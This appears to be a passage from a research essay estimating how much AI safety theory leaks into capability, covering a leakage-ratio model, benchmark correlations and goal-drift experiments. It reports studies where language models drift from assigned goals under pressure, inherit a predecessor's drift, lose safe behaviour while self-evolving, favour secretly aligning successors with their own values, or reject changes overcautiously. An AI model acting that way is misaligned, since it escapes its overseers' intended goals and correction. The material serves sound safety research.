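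A project's leakage ratio is the amount of capability research it produces for each unit of safety research. If 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capability research remain to be done, the highest acceptable ratio is 200/2,000, or 0.1. A project that produces 10 units of safety research and 1 of capability research leaves 1,990 and 199 units, which is still ten to one. If it produces 2 units of capability research instead, 1,990 and 198 remain, and safety research has fallen further behind. Gooen and Shovelain apply this limit to three imaginary projects. A rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 does net harm, while a mathematics paper at 0.09 and technical advocacy at 0.07 do net good.

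The limit becomes stricter once the model includes other people's research. Suppose others produce 10 units of capability research a year. At that rate they will finish in 20 years, so a safety project needs to produce 100 units a year to keep up, even if it leaks nothing. A project that produces 150 units a year can leak at most 5 units of capability research a year, or about 0.03 units for each unit of safety research.

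Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, objected in the comments that safety research might work differently. She expected it to turn the problem of friendly AI into an ordinary AI problem, for example by finding a procedure that would be safe given good enough reinforcement learning. Later advances in reinforcement learning would then also help safety. One of the model's authors replied that it could count finding such a procedure as the remaining safety research. Taylor agreed that the model could fit her view if it had two stages. Finding the procedure would leak little, but making it work would require so much capability research that somebody could build an unfriendly AI first. She concluded that researchers would have to develop those capabilities in secret.

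On this view, a project's leakage ratio can change as its ideas mature. Logical induction might contribute little to AI capabilities while it is too slow to run, but far more if somebody found a fast version.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure the units, since research depends on particular insights and doesn't add up like points in a video game. A defender of the model compared it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy from mostly unknown factors. Such a formula can show which numbers to look for, but nobody has a way to measure how many units a theorem about self-trust is worth. The safety units also cover both keeping a goal and choosing a good one, so even an accurate leakage ratio wouldn't compare capability with goal stability alone.

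### What citations and experts can establish

Researchers can cite a result without using it. *SAHOO*, for example, cites Schmidhuber on Gödel machines and Soares and Fallenstein on alignment, but none of its safeguards uses a theorem about self-trust. It monitors self-improvement with statistics about a model's answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites the tiling paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in its discussion of safeguards. These citations suggest that researchers associate the work with safety, but they don't show that it has made any system safer.

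Adoption is better evidence, because engineers can remove a component and run the system again, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper did with the system's archive. This measures what the component contributes, but not whether the engineers would have thought of it without the theorem. The best evidence for that is independent discovery. If another group finds the same method a year later without knowing the theorem, the theorem probably saved about a year. A lack of citations proves little, since companies keep some methods secret and people may not cite an idea that changed how they think.

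Experts can consider what would have happened without a result, which citation counts don't measure. But the 2016 and 2017 reviews of MIRI's theoretical work mainly assessed how much it would reduce risk, and didn't separately estimate its effect on capability. A more useful survey would have each expert forecast both capability and goal stability, with and without the result. Nobody could check the forecasts for a world without the result, though, and experts with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes.

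### When other safety research aided capability

Learning from human feedback is the best-known case. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a method for teaching AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

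This link is well documented, but a preference for one model's answers doesn't show how much capability the training added. The training may have drawn out abilities the model already had, and people tend to prefer capable models whatever made them capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that two popular measures of human preference for chat models correlate with tests of general capability, at 79% and 62%.

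Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is another case. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task based on this work to find out why a rival type of network was worse at language, and they designed a new network layer to fix the weakness. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, their paper on the layer, cites the work on induction heads as a source of the task, so readers can trace the path from interpretability to network design.

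These cases show that safety research can leak into capabilities. We can't calculate a leakage ratio from them, because nobody knows how soon other researchers would have found the same methods. They are also a poor guide to how much theorems on self-trust leak, since both lines of research involved working directly with trained networks. Comparable evidence about self-trust would be a paper showing that a working system performs worse without a design rule taken from a tiling theorem.

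### Correlating safety with capability

Ren and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish progress in safety from progress in capability without relying on verbal arguments. Their method has three steps:

1. They collect the scores of many models on 12 capability tests and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They calculate the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This gives each model a single capability score, which accounts for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
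3. They rank the models by capability and again by a safety test, then calculate how closely the rankings agree.

Suppose five planners rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. If d is the difference between a planner's two ranks, the squares of the differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for n models gives

1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/[n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For every test in the table, a higher score means safer behaviour.

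| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to obtain harmful answers | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

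"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" reports that scores on about half the safety tests it examined largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model and present this as progress in safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*.

Ren and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about expert opinion. They list plausible arguments for and against treating research on resistance to attacks as distinct from capability research. The answer depended on the test. Scores on older tests based on misleading text closely tracked capability, while scores on tests that try to make models break their rules did the opposite. But Ren and colleagues didn't ask experts to predict the correlations, so they haven't measured how often experts would be wrong.

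A correlation across models also doesn't show what effect a research result had. For example, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probabilities are, has a 96% correlation with accuracy across language models, because it rewards correct answers as well as well-calibrated uncertainty. But if researchers apply two methods of adjusting probabilities to the same model, they can use the Brier score to tell which method works better. A test of self-trust would need a similar comparison within one system.

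Some later work asks models about their successors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a multiple-choice question with an option to secretly align a successor with the model's own values. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements that expressed no preferences but described what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its goal. Models that had learned "you are your objective" approved their own replacement by an identical system in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for the original models. Models trained to identify with something that can exist in several copies tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they had control over it.

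These tests measure a model's attitude to its successor, but not whether that attitude is justified. A model may approve of a successor because it regards the successor as itself, and still be wrong about what it will do. To test whether the trust is justified, researchers would need successors whose later behaviour they already knew. They would then count how often a model accepted the ones that keep the goal and rejected the ones that don't. The method of Ren and colleagues also needs many models that can take the same test. Most current systems don't choose their successors, and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as keeping a goal.

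### A controlled comparison

A small experiment could test for both effects by having copies of the same route planner improve themselves under different rules for accepting changes. Every copy would use the same language model to propose changes and get the same number of attempts and the same computing time.

| Group | When it accepts a change |
| --- | --- |
| Test scores | The new version does better on last month's deliveries |
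| Proof only | The planner proves that the change serves its goal, without a theorem about self-trust |
| Proof with self-trust | The same, but a theorem lets it approve successors that reason as it does |

Comparing systems that require proof with systems that rely on test scores measures the effect of requiring proof. Measuring what the theorem adds requires comparing the two groups that require proof, one with the theorem and one without it. The theorem may mainly add capability compared with proof alone, but mainly add goal stability compared with test scores.

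Each group should run with several goals, such as correct deliveries, the shortest total distance and the largest number of scans. The theorems don't depend on the goal being good, so any benefit should also appear when the planner's goal is to maximize scans. If the benefit appeared only with the delivery goal, something other than the theorems would probably be responsible.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look. "Gain in skill" is the rise in the percentage of an examiner's routing problems that the planner can solve.

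| Result | Gain in skill | Runs that end with a different goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison group without the theorem | 20 points | 30% |
| The theorem adds capability | 30 points | 30% |
| The theorem adds goal stability | 20 points | 5% |
| The theorem adds both | 30 points | 5% |
| The theorem adds neither | 20 points | 30% |
| The theorem makes the planner overcautious | 6 points | 5% |

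Overcaution can look like goal stability, since a planner that rejects every change never loses its goal. To detect this, the experimenters could stop the comparison group after it had accepted as many changes as the group with the theorem. If only 5% of the comparison runs ended with a different goal, the theorem would have protected goals no better than a limit on the number of changes.

About 50 runs per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 5%. Detecting a fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would take about 14,000. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on real software problems takes about two weeks, so only the first fall is practical to detect in systems of that kind.

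The closest existing experiment is in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine). Language models repeatedly revised small programs that must check for permission before acting, such as before publishing something for a user. One aim was to make the programs cheaper to run, which a program could do by storing and reusing the result of a permission check. This was safe until the experimenters introduced permissions that someone higher up could withdraw. The program then acted on permissions that had been withdrawn.

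In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because that program still had a high score from before the change, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When the system updated its scores, every program it selected was safe on the original tests, but three were unsafe on new tests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested two rules on the same failed program and the same proposed replacements. In the 14 cases where the replacements failed too, keeping the current program never restored safety, while returning to the original program always did. In their main study of 288 matched sets of runs, thorough testing produced fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

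The experiment shows that researchers can change only the acceptance rule and measure both safety and useful gains. It doesn't measure the effect of self-trust, because the rules rely on tests, and the language models that revise the programs never change. It also doesn't measure goal drift, because a program that acts on an outdated permission may have the same purpose as before.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends a similar design for systems that revise their own method of improvement. Researchers would copy a system, let one copy use the revised method and the other the old one, and give both the same budget from then on. According to the survey, researchers have focused more on such systems' capability gains than on whether the systems still obey their constraints.

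These experiments can detect only help that comes through the system itself. To test whether a theorem helps builders think more clearly, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to study either that theorem or something else, then compare the systems the teams build.

### Measuring goal drift

The controlled comparison also needs a way to tell whether a planner still has its original goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A model's instructions might be to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. The model then receives news reports and emails that push it towards maximizing profit, but never an instruction to change its goal.

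The drift score compares this run with one without that pressure. If the model puts 80% of its available budget into low-emission companies in the run without pressure and 60% in the run with it, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures drift through inaction, when the model keeps shares it should have sold. Because both scores depend on what the model buys and sells, the researchers don't have to rely on its statements about its goal.

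All four models drifted in at least some settings. When their instructions simply told them to maximize profit, their scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the models first pursued profit as a temporary aim, then had to return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs of this version, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially even after a short first phase. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that models drift because they copy the pattern of their earlier actions.

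*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several adopted its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. This is relevant to successors, which may inherit records as well as code, although here the researchers chose the successor.

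Menon and colleagues also found that unclear instructions can cause behavior that looks like goal drift. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the instructions stated that the budget included shares it already held. Other models identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively, possibly because they lacked the skill.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon instructions that favored security or privacy. A test with a single goal could therefore be misleading, which is another reason to run the controlled comparison with several goals.

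In the investment tests, a model drifts during one long task while its code stays the same. To adapt these tests to self-modification, researchers could give every generation of a planner the same simulated month, first with no record of earlier behaviour and then with its predecessor's records, and see whether the result changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that self-evolving agents can lose safe behaviour and develop other harmful behaviour when their model, memory, tools or way of working changes.

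*SAHOO* measures drift over repeated rounds of self-improvement. Its Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of a model's answers. Across 189 tasks, answer quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index for each subject was between 0.32 and 0.36, below the limit of 0.44.

These results are hard to interpret. The index may count an improvement as drift, because improving an answer changes it. The system also stops a task when the index exceeds its limit, which helps keep the average index low. *SAHOO* reports results with the safeguards in place, so the gains don't show what the safeguards contributed. It also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5% and 91.5%.

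A single score can also hide different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that loses its goal and one that keeps the goal but loses track of what it refers to. A route planner might stop aiming for the right door, or it might still aim for it but confuse two addresses. A theorem about self-trust is more relevant to the first failure than to the second, which better memory might fix.

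*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators have no general criterion for goal drift. Proposed measures are at an early stage, and drift is hard to distinguish from sensible adaptation. If a planner starts using parcel lockers, it may have abandoned its goal or found a better way to achieve it. The experimenters would have to decide which changes were acceptable before seeing the results.

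### When a stable goal improves performance

A planner that keeps its goal will usually deliver more parcels in the long run, even if it is no better at finding routes. Suppose two groups of planners are equally skilled, but only one group has the theorem. A planner delivers 95 of every 100 parcels to the right door while it has the delivery goal, and 40 after losing it. Each planner without the theorem has a 3% chance of losing its goal every month. After two years, about 48% of them still have it (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48), so that group delivers 66 parcels in 100 on average. If the theorem prevents all goal changes, the other group delivers 95. The theorem appears to have made the planners much more capable, although their skill is the same.

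The examiner's routing problems help avoid this mistake because they state the goal each time. A planner that now prefers scans might still solve them well. But it might ignore the instructions, and then its low score would reflect its new goal rather than a lack of skill.

If the planner stores its goal in an identifiable part of its code, the experimenters could separate the two effects more reliably by restoring the original goal after every change in both groups. If the advantage of 29 parcels disappeared, it came from goal stability. If the planners with the theorem still did better, the theorem had also helped them find better routes. With a neural network, the experimenters could repeat the goal in the instructions, but they might be unable to remove a different goal that training had produced.

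Capability can affect measured stability too. In the investment test with a temporary aim, the most capable models generally kept to their goals best. But when given simple instructions to maximize profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than their smaller counterparts. Researchers could find out which pattern is more common by applying Ren and colleagues' method to drift scores. In the controlled experiment, they could compare planners that had reached the same skill level.

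Developers already have a practical reason to reduce drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats correcting drift as part of making agents reliable on long tasks, although *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose goal changes from one whose actions become less accurate. A company that cares only about profit might therefore adopt a theorem that only keeps goals stable. In the example, the theorem raises deliveries by 29 in 100 without adding any skill. The absence of a skill gain shows how the theorem works, but the extra deliveries matter for leakage because a careless competitor could gain them too.
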